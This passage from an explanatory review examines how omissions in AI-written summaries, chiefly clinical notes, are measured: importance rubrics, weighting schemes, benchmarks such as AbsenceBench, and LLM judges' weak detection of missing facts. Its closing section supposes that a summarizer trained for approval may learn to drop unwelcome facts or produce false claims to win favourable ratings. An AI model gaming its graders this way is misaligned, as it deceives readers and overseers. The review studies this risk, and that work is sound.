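Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1. The two random markers would get 0.

Fox and colleagues provide strong evidence for the sceptic. They had two frontier models grade the importance of the same 171 details from medical consultations as critical, supporting or peripheral, without written criteria. The models gave the same grade 66% of the time, but chance alone would have produced about 59%, so kappa was only 0.177. Most of the disagreement ran in one direction. Of the 52 details that one model called supporting, the other called 37 critical. The models may have disagreed more about how serious an error must be to count as critical than about which details were more important.

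### What a written rubric changes

Fox and colleagues then wrote a rubric. It asks graders to suppose that the note got the detail wrong or left it out, and to work through these steps in order:

1. If a competent doctor would plausibly act differently because of the error, the detail is critical.
2. If the error removes a safeguard or creates a hidden risk, the detail is also critical.
3. If the error only makes the note a materially weaker record, the detail is supporting.
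4. Otherwise, the detail is peripheral.

A drug allergy is critical, for example, while a patient's occupation is usually supporting and small talk is peripheral.

Two models using the rubric reached a kappa of 0.662 on 683 details. Comparing this with the 0.177 measured without the rubric overstates the rubric's effect, because the two tests used different pairs of models and different details. Using the rubric in the original, harder comparison raised kappa to between 0.50 and 0.56, which is still a large improvement.

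Consistent grades can still be too severe. One model graded 472 details both with and without the rubric, and it called 64% of them critical with the rubric, compared with 51% without it. The physician who wrote the rubric graded 20 facts without seeing the models' grades. According to Fox and colleagues, the physician matched the models on 14 facts and was one grade away on the other six, but rated only three of the models' seven critical facts as critical. A clinician with no other role in the study graded 12 errors from the census of AI scribes, matching the rubric-based grade on nine and differing by one grade on the other three.

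The rubric's stated purpose, to help the next clinician decide what to do, is its answer to the sceptic. Similarly, Sparck Jones's test for book reviews is whether librarians would still buy the same books. An insurer checking a bill would need a different rubric, and high agreement doesn't show that the clinician's needs should come first.

How much experts agree also depends on which facts they judge. In *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026), two clinicians judged the importance of every sentence in 46 medical documents and agreed almost perfectly. Agreement was much lower between the two clinicians who reviewed suggested omissions for Lin and colleagues.

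| Graders | What they judged | Same answer | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two models, no rubric (Fox and colleagues) | Importance of 171 details | 66% | 0.18 |
| Two models, with rubric (Fox and colleagues) | Importance of 683 details | 87% | 0.66 |
| Two clinicians (Bedi and colleagues) | Importance of every sentence, in three collections | 96–98% | 0.88–0.96 |
| Two clinicians (Lin and colleagues) | Omissions suggested by the team's detector | 72% | 0.43 |
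| Two clinicians (Lin and colleagues) | Omissions suggested by a pipeline of LLM judges | 74% | 0.18 |

Clinicians can agree about most of a record and still disagree about many of the facts that an omission detector flags, probably because a full record contains many easy cases, such as routine statements that nobody would put in a summary. The detector flags only sentences it has rated as important and missing, so more of them are borderline.

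### Asking experts for a list

The most direct solution is for an expert to write down what matters before anyone sees the output. Ismail, Chen and Merali (2026) did this for five difficult medical scenarios in *A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models*. A clinician wrote each scenario and an ideal answer, and the answer was then split into separate criteria, weighted from 1 (trivial) to 5 (critical). A second clinician then checked the list for missing criteria and poorly chosen weights.

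Expert lists have gaps too. Fox and colleagues compared their own fact sheets for 30 invented consultations with sheets that a model extracted from the transcripts. The model's sheets included 13 important facts, across seven consultations, that their own sheets lacked. Most were advice about when to seek further help, or symptoms whose absence mattered to the diagnosis.

Experts also have different priorities. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) describes two doctors who checked the facts in AI-written conclusions. Their agreement rose by about 0.11 to 0.17 after they discussed the cases they disagreed on, so some of their disagreements came from unclear standards. But according to the paper, other disagreements can reflect "legitimate differences" in what experts prioritize, and discussion may only hide those.

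Another drawback is that each new source needs its own list. This is manageable for a benchmark with five scenarios, but not for a hospital that summarizes thousands of records.

### Weighting a fact by its effect on a decision

In *MED-OMIT*, Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues (2023) summarize a patient's account of their symptoms and history, and weight each omitted fact by its role in a simulated diagnosis rather than by its importance in general.

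A language model reads the conversation and lists up to ten possible diagnoses. It also extracts the facts, identifies those missing from the summary and grades each fact's importance to the diagnoses. A missing critical fact adds 1 to the penalty, an important one 0.5 and any other 0.1. In one example, a summary about a tired, dizzy patient omits her low hemoglobin, which adds 1, and her trip to Vermont, which adds 0.1.

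Those grades could undervalue a fact that points to an unlikely but serious illness. The model therefore also groups facts that support or count against each diagnosis for the same reason. A fact in a group of n scores 1/n, and its final penalty is its highest score. Pain and swelling at the same joint both suggest inflammation, so each scores 1/2. A fondness for iceberg lettuce would normally score 0.1, but if it is the only fact supporting a *Listeria* infection, it scores 1.

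A summary's total penalty is the sum of the weights of its omitted facts. Schumacher and colleagues compared eight models and found that weighting the omissions did not change the models' ranking. GPT-4 averaged 3.72 omissions and a total penalty of 2.41, while Llama 2 averaged 9.82 omissions and a penalty of 6.45. For all eight models, the average penalty per omission was between 0.62 and 0.66. By this measure, the better models left out fewer facts, but those facts were about as important on average as the ones the weaker models left out. The weights are therefore more useful for judging individual summaries than for ranking models.

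Three doctors agreed with 89.3% of the method's importance grades in a sample of 330 facts. This probably overstates the method's accuracy, because the doctors saw each grade before deciding whether to change it. They judged whether the summary had omitted each fact without seeing the method's answer, and their judgments matched it 80% of the time.

The method undervalues facts that matter for reasons other than diagnosis. Suppose a patient says that they can't afford their tablets. This may not help to identify the illness, so omitting it could carry a penalty of only 0.1, even though it could decide whether the treatment works. The simulated diagnosis can also be wrong, and a fact that points to an illness missing from the list may get little weight. One could simulate other decisions, such as choosing a treatment or planning a discharge, but someone would have to choose those decisions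 and weigh them against each other.

### Learning from past summaries

OmitEHR, the detector built by Lin and colleagues, bases its standard on what clinicians included in past summaries. It is trained on 5,000 hospital admissions whose summaries were written before language models were widely used. For each sentence in a new record, it estimates the chance that a clinician would have included the content, using the wording, the type of note, the sentence's position and how often it recurs. A language model then checks whether the new summary covers the 100 highest-ranked sentences.

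The team compared OmitEHR with a pipeline in which GPT-5-mini rated the importance of every sentence. Both used the same model to check coverage, so any difference came from how they determined importance. The table gives the results of the clinicians' review of 25 summaries.

| Average per summary | OmitEHR | LLM judges |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions confirmed by at least one clinician | 5.64 | 3.32 |
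| Omissions confirmed by both clinicians | 2.84 | 0.68 |

This is good evidence that the importance step makes a large difference. Clinicians' reasons for rejecting suggestions also support this. Of the 179 OmitEHR suggestions that at least one clinician rejected, 146 were rejected as unimportant and only 66 as already covered by the summary (some for both reasons).

It is less clear that learning from the past is generally better than asking a model. The two methods did about equally well on their first suggestion for each summary, and OmitEHR did better only on later suggestions. On a separate set of 300 sentences labelled by clinicians, GPT-5-mini was slightly better at ranking importance, though the difference could have been due to chance.

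Labels based on past summaries also repeat those summaries' omissions. The team labelled a training sentence unimportant if it supported nothing in the clinician's summary, however much it mattered to the patient. Fox and colleagues found that clinicians' notes each lacked several important facts. If clinicians rarely record whether a patient has help at home, the detector will learn to treat this as unimportant and won't flag a new summary that leaves it out.

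### Letting a model score importance

CARE also uses a language model to rate importance, but Bedi and colleagues add a statistical limit on how much the system may miss. GPT-5-mini rates every source sentence five times for importance and five times for coverage, and the system averages the ratings. It shows the clinician any sentence that scores above one threshold for importance and another for absence from the summary.

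The team sets the thresholds using documents in which GPT-5 has labelled the omissions. It starts with a pair of thresholds so low that the clinician would see almost everything, then tries stricter pairs in a fixed order. For each pair, a statistical test checks whether the average share of omissions that the clinician wouldn't see is below a target, such as 15%. The team stops at the first pair that fails and uses the passing pair that shows clinicians the fewest sentences. This gives 95% confidence that the average share missed is within the target.

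The two thresholds have to be set together. When the researchers set the importance threshold first and added an untested coverage threshold, the system missed between 19% and 50% of omissions, depending on the collection. With the full procedure, it missed between 2% and 10%.

Meeting the target can mean showing clinicians a lot of text. CARE showed them 26% to 29% of the source sentences in the two collections with the shortest documents, but 62% to 72% in the three with longer ones. For one hospital's discharge records, that was about 236 sentences per patient.

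Three clinicians tried CARE in 75 reviews. They noticed 50.4% of the labelled omissions without it, while 79.0% were either noticed by the clinician or flagged by CARE with it, and the reviews took no longer. But in an automated check, the clinicians' edits reduced omissions by similar amounts with and without CARE, so the flags may not have improved the final summaries.

The main weakness is that GPT-5 decided what was important, using one human-written summary as a guide, so the 95% confidence applies only to omissions as GPT-5 defined them. When Bedi and colleagues used two clinicians' labels for 15 consultations instead, the share missed was 6.7% by one clinician's standard and 21.0% by the other's, and the second figure exceeds the 15% target. The sample was small, but it shows that a statistical guarantee can't settle a disagreement about importance. CARE also weights all omissions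 equally, so a missed allergy counts the same as a missed minor symptom. The team leaves weighting by severity to future work.

### Why a simple average misleads

Even a good list of key facts can produce a misleading score. Suppose one summary of the footbridge report includes seven of the eight key facts but omits the corroded cable, while another includes only the cable and one other fact. If every fact counts equally, the first scores 87.5% and the second 25%.

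Weighting the facts helps, but it may not be enough. If the cable has a weight of 5 and the other seven facts have a weight of 1 each, the first summary scores 7/12 (58%) and the second 6/12 (50%). The summary that could get someone killed still scores higher, because it includes enough minor facts to outweigh the critical one it omits.

Ismail and colleagues report results that make this more than a theoretical worry. They tested three models on their five scenarios, which involved medical reasoning rather than summarization, and calculated how often each model met criteria of each weight:

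| Weight | Number of criteria | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT 5.4 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (trivial) | 10 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 90.0% |
| 2 | 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 44 | 27.3% | 34.1% | 45.5% |
| 4 | 21 | 23.8% | 38.1% | 38.1% |
| 5 (critical) | 108 | 32.4% | 32.4% | 41.7% |

Of the 108 critical criteria, 55 were not met by any of the three models. One of these required the answer to use a falling blood marker as evidence that a patient's heart failure was no longer causing fluid overload, but all three models kept to the original diagnosis.

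Ismail and colleagues describe the results as an inversion of clinical priority, which is a little too strong. Only ten criteria were trivial, and success rates do not fall steadily from weight 3 to weight 5. The team also kept only scenarios on which the models averaged below 60%, and one scenario accounts for 33 of the 55 criteria that no model met. With so few trivial criteria, an unweighted average would hardly have hidden the problem. Gemini would have scored 33% overall, against 32% on the critical criteria. But if half the criteria had been trivial and half critical, the same success rates would have given it 56%.

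In *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) cite this study when they argue that one safety-critical omission should cap the whole score. With a cap of 40%, the footbridge summary that omits the cable would drop from 58% to 40%, below the one that mentions it. *MedConsultBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that consult with patients, already caps scores similarly, but for dangerous prescriptions instead of omissions.

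A cap makes the choice of critical facts matter much more. If a grader marks a minor fact as critical, a good summary that omits it fails. Fox and colleagues' physician downgraded four of the seven facts that models had labeled critical, so such mistakes could be common. A long list of critical facts causes a different problem. In each of Ismail and colleagues' scenarios, there were at least two critical criteria that no model met, so a cap triggered by a single miss would have applied to all 15 answers and done little to separate good ones from bad. Caps probably work best with a few facts that experts agree on in advance.

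A second paper by the same team, *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026), suggests reporting critical errors separately instead. The people who write a test case name the dangerous omissions before they see any responses, and a response with one of these omissions gets a flag beside its score. Evaluators then don't have to choose an arbitrary cap, and readers can see what went wrong. But nobody has tested whether different graders would apply the rubric the same way, and a leaderboard that sorts by the main score could still hide the flags.

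### When a metric expects every fact

A metric can also avoid judging importance by treating every missing fact as a fault. In *Focus On Facts*, Adeola (2026) trained an embedding model that does something close to this, although the aim was to recognize the same facts in different words. The model turns each text into a list of numbers so that a program can measure how similar two texts are. Adeola trained it to place a text closer to a reworded version with all the same facts than to a near-copy with one fact changed. After training, it did so in only 29% of test cases, up from 0.4%.

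Adeola then scored 1,600 news summaries from SummEval, a collection with expert ratings, by their similarity to the source articles. The table shows how well these scores correlated with two of the ratings before and after training.

| Expert rating | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency with the source | 0.206 | 0.020 |
| Relevance of the selected content | 0.412 | 0.120 |

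The experts gave a perfect consistency rating to one summary, about Chelsea's interest in the footballer Yoshinori Muto. Its similarity score fell from 0.91 before training to 0.45 afterwards because the article contained details that the summary left out. Adeola calls this an omission penalty.

The penalty may not explain the whole decline. The trained model also gave high scores to some false summaries that mentioned the right names, including one that mixed real Liverpool players and staff with invented claims about drug use, and the original model's correlation with consistency was already weak. But the fall in the relevance correlation is expected from a metric that penalizes every missing fact, because experts give high relevance ratings to summaries that keep only the important content.

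## Can language-model judges notice what is missing?

Unless an LLM judge is given a list of key facts to look for, it has to compare the source with the summary and work out what is missing. In 2025, language models did surprisingly badly at a very simple version of this task, and LLM judges of medical notes have since shown a similar weakness. These judges do better when they first list the facts in the source and then check the note for each one, but they still miss most omissions unless they also raise many false alarms.

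### Finding deleted lines

For *AbsenceBench* (2025), Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues gave 14 models an original document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines deleted, and asked them to list the missing lines. The documents were poems, sequences of numbers and proposed code changes. The poetry prompt describes a student who is reciting from memory and wants to know which lines they skipped. A simple program could find every missing line by comparing the two texts.

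The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning turned on, had an average F1 of 71.2%. It scored 95.4% on numbers and 87.3% on poems, but only 30.9% on code, where no model did better than 40%.

Models found added lines much more easily than deleted ones. When Fu and colleagues inserted lines from the Harry Potter books, the three models they tested scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on code. When they deleted lines instead, the same models scored between 30% and 74% on poems and between 29% and 36% on code. The comparison is a little unfair, because a line from Harry Potter stands out in a computer program, whereas a deleted line may leave the surrounding text looking normal.

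The proposed explanation involves attention, the mechanism that lets a language model draw on particular parts of its input as it writes. A model can attend to an inserted line, but a deleted line leaves nothing in the copy to attend to. To test this, Fu and colleagues put a marker reading "missing line" at every gap. Average F1 rose from 66.9% to 83.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and by at least as many points for the two other models tested. The improvement fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the markers also reveal where the gaps are and how many lines to look for, which would help any reader.

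These scores are now mainly of historical interest. In *Croissant Tasks* (2026), Benjelloun, Bianco and colleagues had AI agents rebuild AbsenceBench from a written specification and run it on Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model. The model scored about 98.6% on poems and 100% on numbers, so those tasks are close to solved. On code it scored 23.4% or 44.7%, depending on how the agents set up the test. In June 2026, the AbsenceBench leaderboard still listed only the original 2025 models. Models have improved greatly since those came out, and a model that can run code could simply compare the two files.

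Fu and colleagues warn that solving the benchmark wouldn't show that a model can handle omissions in general. Every omission in it is a deleted line, and the model sees the original and the shortened text side by side. A model judging summaries also has to allow for rewording and decide which omissions matter.

### Eight judges of medical notes

Fox and colleagues tested LLM judges on this harder task. Each judge read the transcript of a consultation and one clinical note, without a complete note for comparison. The main test used 495 pairs from the team's benchmark, of which 293 had a planted omission and 202 had added or altered content.

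They measured performance in two ways. The first, *paired discrimination*, has the judge score both notes in a pair separately and measures the share of pairs in which the flawed note gets the lower score, with ties counting half. The best of the eight judges scored the note with the omission lower in 43% of pairs and scored the two notes equally in 41%, so its paired discrimination was 0.43 + 0.41/2, or about 0.63, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

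Paired discrimination shows whether an omission affects the score at all, but a hospital has only one note and needs to know whether to trust it. The second measure is therefore the detection rate, which is how often a judge flags a note with an omission. It is reported with the false-alarm rate, which is how often the judge flags a clean note, because a judge that flagged every note would catch every omission. Fox and colleagues call detection usable if the detection rate is clearly higher than the false-alarm rate and the false-alarm rate is at most 10%.

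The eight designs differ in three ways. The judge either checks only whether the transcript supports the note, or also checks whether anything important is missing from the note. It either answers yes or no, or gives a score from 0 to 10. It answers either once, or eight times with the answers combined. All eight designs used the same GPT model with reasoning turned off. The table shows four of them.

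| What the judge checked and how it answered | Paired, added or altered content | Paired, omissions | Notes with omissions flagged | Clean notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support only, yes/no, once | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Support only, score, once | 0.911 | 0.549 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Support and completeness, yes/no, eight times | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Support and completeness, score, eight times | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

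Across the eight designs, paired discrimination was 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content and 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. Four designs had instructions to check only whether the source supported the summary, so their poor results on omissions aren't surprising. The other four are more informative, because they had explicit instructions to look for missing information and still reached only 0.54 to 0.63.

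None of the eight designs detected omissions in single notes well enough to be useful. The designs that gave scores flagged notes with omissions about as rarely as clean notes. The yes/no designs that checked completeness flagged about 40% of notes with omissions, but also about a third of clean notes.

More elaborate judges also scored lower on omissions than on other errors. The best single prompt the team wrote by hand, which included eight worked examples about omissions, scored 0.639 on omissions and 0.754 on other errors. G-Eval, the rating method compared with FineSurE in 2024, scored 0.568 on omissions and 0.890 on other errors.

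### Changes that didn't help enough

One of the judges that Fox and colleagues tested came from their own company's evaluation software. Its prompt includes the line "omissions are NOT errors". This makes sense for a judge that measures only faithfulness, but a reader could easily take a pass from it to mean the whole note is good. The team tried deleting the line and, separately, replacing it with an instruction to report omissions.

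| Treatment of omissions in the prompt | Paired, omissions | Notes with omissions flagged | Clean notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| "omissions are NOT errors" | 0.518 | 16.4% | 12.1% |
| Line deleted | 0.505 | 13.1% | 12.1% |
| Instruction to report omissions | 0.556 | 25.6% | 12.1% |

Deleting the line didn't help, so the exclusion wasn't what made the judge miss omissions. The explicit instruction did help, without causing more false alarms. But the judge remained far worse at detecting omissions than at detecting added or altered content, on which the original version scored 0.886.

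The three choices behind the eight designs had small effects too. On average, asking about completeness and using a score instead of yes or no each raised paired discrimination on omissions by 0.05, and asking eight times instead of once raised it by 0.04. On single notes, these changes mostly affected how often the judge flagged a problem. For example, when the judge answered yes or no once, asking about completeness raised detection from 9.6% to 40.3%, but also raised false alarms from 8.9% to 31.8%.

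Fox and colleagues also used GEPA, an automated method that uses a language model to rewrite a judge's prompt based on the judge's mistakes and keeps the new version if it scores better. One rewritten prompt scored 5.2 points higher than the original on paired discrimination in the 20 consultations used to select it, but 2.3 points lower in 47 new consultations. Another gained only 0.4 points on the new consultations. The 5.2-point gain was probably noise, which is a risk whenever a prompt is chosen using a small sample.

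The optimizer may also have failed because it tested every prompt with reasoning turned off and a short limit on the answer. In an early run, the winning prompt told the judge to list the facts in the transcript and check them one at a time, but these settings left the judge little room to do so.

### Listing the facts first

Two methods did improve detection, and both start by listing what the note should contain. The first is a pipeline that Fox and colleagues designed:

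1. A model reads the transcript, but not the note, and lists the clinically important facts, about 39 per consultation.
2. A second step removes unsupported and duplicate facts, and grades the rest as critical, supporting or peripheral.
3. The judge decides whether the note contains each fact fully, partly or not at all, and looks again for any that seem absent.
4. The pipeline flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

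The second method uses the optimizer's early winning prompt unchanged, but turns on reasoning and allows longer answers. In a single call, the judge lists the facts, checks them and scores the note out of 10. Clean notes nearly always scored 10, so the team flagged any note that scored below 10 in at least two of three runs.

| | Pipeline | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
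| Notes with a critical omission flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Clean notes flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Reported cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |
| What a flag contains | The missing fact, its severity and a quotation from the transcript | A score below 10 |

Both methods are usable by the team's definition, but neither is accurate enough to be used to certify that a note is complete. The single prompt misses nearly two-thirds of the notes with omissions, and the pipeline misses three-quarters. The pipeline's flags are easier to act on, though, because a doctor can quickly check whether a note records an allergy to clindamycin, an antibiotic. With a score of 9 from the single prompt, the doctor has to reread the note against the transcript.

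A further experiment separated the effect of giving the judge a list of facts from that of asking for a verdict on each one. On the 47 held-out consultations, an ordinary judge had a paired discrimination of 0.570 on omissions. Adding the pipeline's list of facts to its prompt, while still asking for one overall score, raised this to 0.634. A simpler version of the pipeline, which gives a separate verdict on each fact, reached 0.786. So about a third of the improvement came from the list and the rest from the separate verdicts. Even with the list, the ordinary judge used only four different scores for 198 notes, so a missing fact often didn't change the score.

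Checking a list of facts was worse than the single prompt at detecting added or altered content. The share of facts that the pipeline found in each note is a recall-type measure, and its paired discrimination on such content was only 0.661, compared with 0.978 for the single prompt on the same pairs. Anyone who uses the pipeline therefore also needs a faithfulness judge.

### Flagging one missing fact instead of averaging

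The pipeline produces about 38 verdicts for each note, and combining them into the share of facts covered is a poor way to detect omissions. Average coverage was 0.953 for clean notes and 0.929 for notes with an omission, a gap of 2.4 percentage points. One fact out of 38 is worth 2.6 points, so a missing fact lowers the score by about the expected amount, but this drop is too small to stand out from the ordinary differences between notes.

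An average also lets minor facts make up for a missing critical one, as in the footbridge summaries. Flagging a note whenever a critical fact is missing avoids both problems. On the held-out consultations, this rule caught 20.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged one of the 47 clean notes. A coverage threshold applied to the same verdicts, set to produce the same false-alarm rate, caught only 7.6%.

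The rule depends on the severity grades. When Fox and colleagues also flagged notes for missing supporting facts, detection rose to 59.0%, but false alarms rose to 35.7%, because good notes often leave such facts out. The grades are also uncertain. A physician on the team regraded ten of the facts that had triggered the rule, without seeing the original grades, and rated only one as critical. After looking at more context, the physician rated six as critical and considered all ten clinically important.

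The team came up with the rule after looking at the held-out results, which could have made it seem better than it is. But the rule caught 27.8% of the 162 omissions outside that set, so it doesn't seem to work only on the results that prompted it.

### Does the benchmark favour the pipeline?

The most serious objection is that the test is circular. Fox and colleagues built the benchmark by extracting facts from transcripts and removing some of them from notes. The pipeline also extracts facts from transcripts, partly with the same models, so it may do well because it reconstructs the fact list used to build the benchmark.

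Their reply has three main parts. First, a cruder fact-checking method, with its own prompts and a different model extracting the facts, did about as well as the pipeline on the same pairs (0.801 against 0.786). Second, the model that extracted the benchmark's facts had recovered almost every fact that people had written down for invented consultations. Third, a physician reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and the best ordinary judge disagreed. Without knowing which system had produced which verdict, the physician agreed with the pipeline every time.

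This is good evidence that the pipeline's advantage doesn't come from particular prompts or models, but weaker evidence that the pipeline finds the omissions clinicians care about. The benchmark tests whether facts from the transcript appear in the note, and any method that lists those facts is well suited to that test. The physician was also one of the authors, and no outside clinician has labelled the planted omissions. Fox and colleagues call this the main unresolved question about the benchmark's validity.

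They also tried the methods on 261 notes from their census of commercial AI scribes, including 87 with an omission verified in the census. Using the same rules as before, the pipeline flagged 51.7% of those 87 notes and the single prompt flagged 85.1%. But the two methods also flagged 22.4% and 44.2%, respectively, of the notes with no errors found in the census. Some of these may not be false alarms, because the census did not count many arguable omissions as errors.

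With a stricter threshold set by the team, the single prompt caught 32.2% of the notes with omissions at a false-alarm rate of 5.2%. The best ordinary judge caught 29.9% at 9.8%. The single prompt was still better, but by much less than on the benchmark. The team didn't adjust the pipeline in the same way, so its false-alarm rate on real notes remains too high for practical use. However, the pipeline's flags were often right about what was missing. It flagged 45 notes with verified omissions, and in 34 of them the flag identified the same fact as the census, according to a word-matching check.

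### Other models and more reasoning

The finding that ordinary judges have no usable detection applies to one GPT model with reasoning turned off. When Fox and colleagues repeated two of the eight designs with a Gemini model, paired discrimination was again much lower for omissions (0.551 and 0.683) than for other errors (0.951 and 0.961). But a Gemini judge that gave one score for both support and completeness, without using a list of facts, flagged 19% to 21% of notes with omissions and only 1% to 4% of clean ones. That meets the team's own definition of usable detection.

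The pipeline's advantage was smaller with Gemini as well. At a false-alarm rate of 2.1%, the pipeline caught 22.1% of the notes with omissions and the ordinary judge caught 16.5%.

Gemini may have done better because it is a better judge or because it used reasoning, which the team couldn't turn off. To measure the effect of reasoning separately, they allowed the GPT model to reason more and kept the prompts the same. The table shows paired discrimination on omissions in the held-out consultations.

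| Prompt | No reasoning | High reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 0.570 | 0.670 |
| Ordinary prompt with the list of facts | 0.634 | 0.699 |
| Hand-written prompt with eight examples | 0.635 | 0.649 |
| Optimizer's prompt | 0.546 | 0.669 |
| Simpler pipeline, one verdict per fact | 0.786 | not tested |

Reasoning closed about half the gap between the ordinary prompt and the pipeline, but barely helped the hand-written prompt. Reasoning also improved detection of added and altered content, so omissions remained harder to detect.

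With reasoning, the ordinary prompt did as well as the optimizer's prompt, which tells the judge to list the facts. The single-prompt method was usable because it gave clean notes a perfect score, but the team didn't test whether the ordinary prompt would do the same. It is therefore unclear how much of that method's success comes from its instructions rather than the reasoning.

### Facts that survive elsewhere in the note

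Both methods fail when a fact's main statement is missing but the fact still appears elsewhere in the note. The pipeline flagged none of the 57 omissions of this kind. The single prompt flagged four (7%), about the same rate at which it flagged clean notes. When the fact was missing from the note entirely, the single prompt flagged 53% of omissions.

Judges that look for each fact in the whole note can fail here because the fact is still there, though usually not in the expected place. The surviving statement was under a different heading in 55 of the 61 cases in the full benchmark.

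In 37 of the 61 cases, the fact was missing from the section where it belonged but appeared in the assessment or plan. One could argue that these notes are complete and that the judge is right not to flag them, since someone who read the whole note could still find the fact. But a clinician who checked only that section would miss it.

Excluding these 57 cases would raise the main detection rates from 36.9% to 44% for the single prompt and from 24.6% to 31% for the pipeline. Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section of a note separately, but they haven't tested this.

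### Evidence from other tasks

In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026), DeLucia, Huang and colleagues found a similar weakness when judges assessed answers to patients' questions. They tested three models with several kinds of grading instructions on two datasets. One had 540 chatbot answers about prenatal care and young adults' mental health, in which clinicians had marked omissions and their potential harm. The other had 1,281 conversations from HealthBench, a collection with grading criteria written by clinicians.

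The judges' AUC was 0.49 to 0.56 on the first dataset and 0.50 to 0.66 on HealthBench. AUC is the same measure as the AUROC reported for COVERAGE-TRACE, and 0.5 is chance. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have had to review at least 90% of all the answers, so the judges would have saved them almost no work.

Adding worked examples mostly made the judges more willing to call an answer incomplete. Llama 3.3's AUC on HealthBench improved the most, from 0.53 to 0.63, but GPT-5 Mini's fell from 0.64 to 0.58.

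Judges could also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. When a judge and a clinician both rated an answer incomplete, they identified the same main omission in only 24.6% of cases and entirely different ones in 30.2%. These percentages are approximate because GPT-5 Mini made the comparisons. For one answer about lifting weights during pregnancy, the clinician wanted a warning about weights that could fall on the abdomen, but the judge listed missing advice on when to stop exercising and on conditions that make it unsafe. Software that rewrote answers based on such verdicts would often add something the clinician hadn't asked for and leave the original gap.

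The HealthBench figures are weaker evidence than they appear because GPT-4.1, not clinicians, checked each answer against the clinicians' criteria. DeLucia and colleagues counted an answer as complete if it met at least 75% of those criteria. The first dataset doesn't have this problem, and the judges did even worse on it.

Much of the judges' difficulty probably lies in knowing what belongs on a checklist. When they wrote their own checklists for the first dataset, AUC was 0.50 to 0.51. On HealthBench, where they received the clinicians' criteria, it was 0.85 to 0.93. DeLucia and colleagues rightly exclude the HealthBench result, because the labels came from the same criteria, but it does show that models largely agree about what an answer lacks once they have the same list. Knowing what to check for should be easier when judging a summary, because the judge can take the facts from the source.

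The weakness also appears outside medicine. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), Chen, Chen and colleagues had models review answer keys, such as a list of all the words in a given set that contain a double letter. The models detected wrongly added answers six to seven times as often as missing ones. On keys whose correct contents were known exactly, GPT-5.1 reported missing answers no more often for incomplete keys than for complete ones.

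Chen and colleagues also found that models were better at judging whether a single word belonged in a key than at writing the whole key, and that the keys the models wrote failed mostly by leaving words out. This could be a problem for methods that start by listing facts, because a fact missing from the list never gets checked. But when a simple rule defined the right answers, reasoning reduced GPT-5.1's F1 gap between the two tasks from 0.26 to 0.01.

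Despite these results, LLM judges may still be reliable in other ways. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 134 studies in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* and found that judges often agreed moderately or strongly with experts, although agreement varied a lot by task. But a judge can agree with experts about accuracy, clarity and tone and still miss what a summary leaves out, so good overall agreement is weak evidence that it notices omissions.

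### Do people have the same blind spot?

People miss omissions too, but it isn't clear that they miss them more often than other errors. The closest comparison is a second 2025 study led by Biro, *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*. According to the PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary-care physicians each received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts had planted errors, and the physicians could edit each reply before sending it.

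The physicians missed most of the errors. The medical reference service epocrates reports that 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal adequately with each error, and that 35% to 45% of the flawed drafts were sent unedited. Fox and colleagues note that the physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. They tentatively conclude that the large gap between catching omissions and catching factual errors is specific to machine judges.

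Four planted errors and 20 physicians are too few to support a firm conclusion. The task also differed, because the physicians were answering messages instead of checking a note against a transcript. They may have missed both kinds of error because they were skimming, in which case a more careful review could still show that one kind is easier to catch.

People's detection rates also vary widely with the task. In the published studies that Fox and colleagues collected, reviewers caught between about 25% and 92% of errors, depending partly on whether they had the source in front of them. In the trial of CARE, which flags possible omissions, clinicians working without it noticed about half of the labelled omissions. That is more than either method caught on the benchmark of medical notes, but the texts and the definitions of an omission differed. No study has yet tested people and LLM judges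 on the same summaries, with the same sources and planted omissions.

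## Does training for approval push a summarizer towards leaving things out?

It might, but in the most direct evidence, training on people's preferences made summaries of short posts more complete. With long sources that raters don't read in full, though, a summarizer could gain approval by leaving out facts that readers would rather not hear. Experiments on other tasks support parts of this argument, but also show that training for approval can produce false claims instead of omissions.

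### How models learn from ratings

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained models to summarize posts from the website Reddit. Their method has three steps, which they could repeat:

1. People compare two summaries of the same post and choose the better one.
2. A second model, called the reward model, learns to predict these choices and gives each summary a score.
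3. The summarizer writes new summaries, and training makes it more likely to write the kind that score well.

The third step also includes a penalty for drifting too far from the original summarizer. The full reward for a summary is

R = r − β log(p_new ÷ p_old)

where r is the reward model's score, p_new and p_old are the probabilities that the current and original summarizers give to the summary, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates what people like. When Stiennon and colleagues optimized too hard against an early reward model, people liked the summaries less even though the model predicted that they would like them more.

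This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). An LLM judge or an automatic metric can also supply the ratings. An *approval-seeking summarizer* is one whose training or incentives reward favourable ratings from any grader, human or automated.

### An illustration of the incentive

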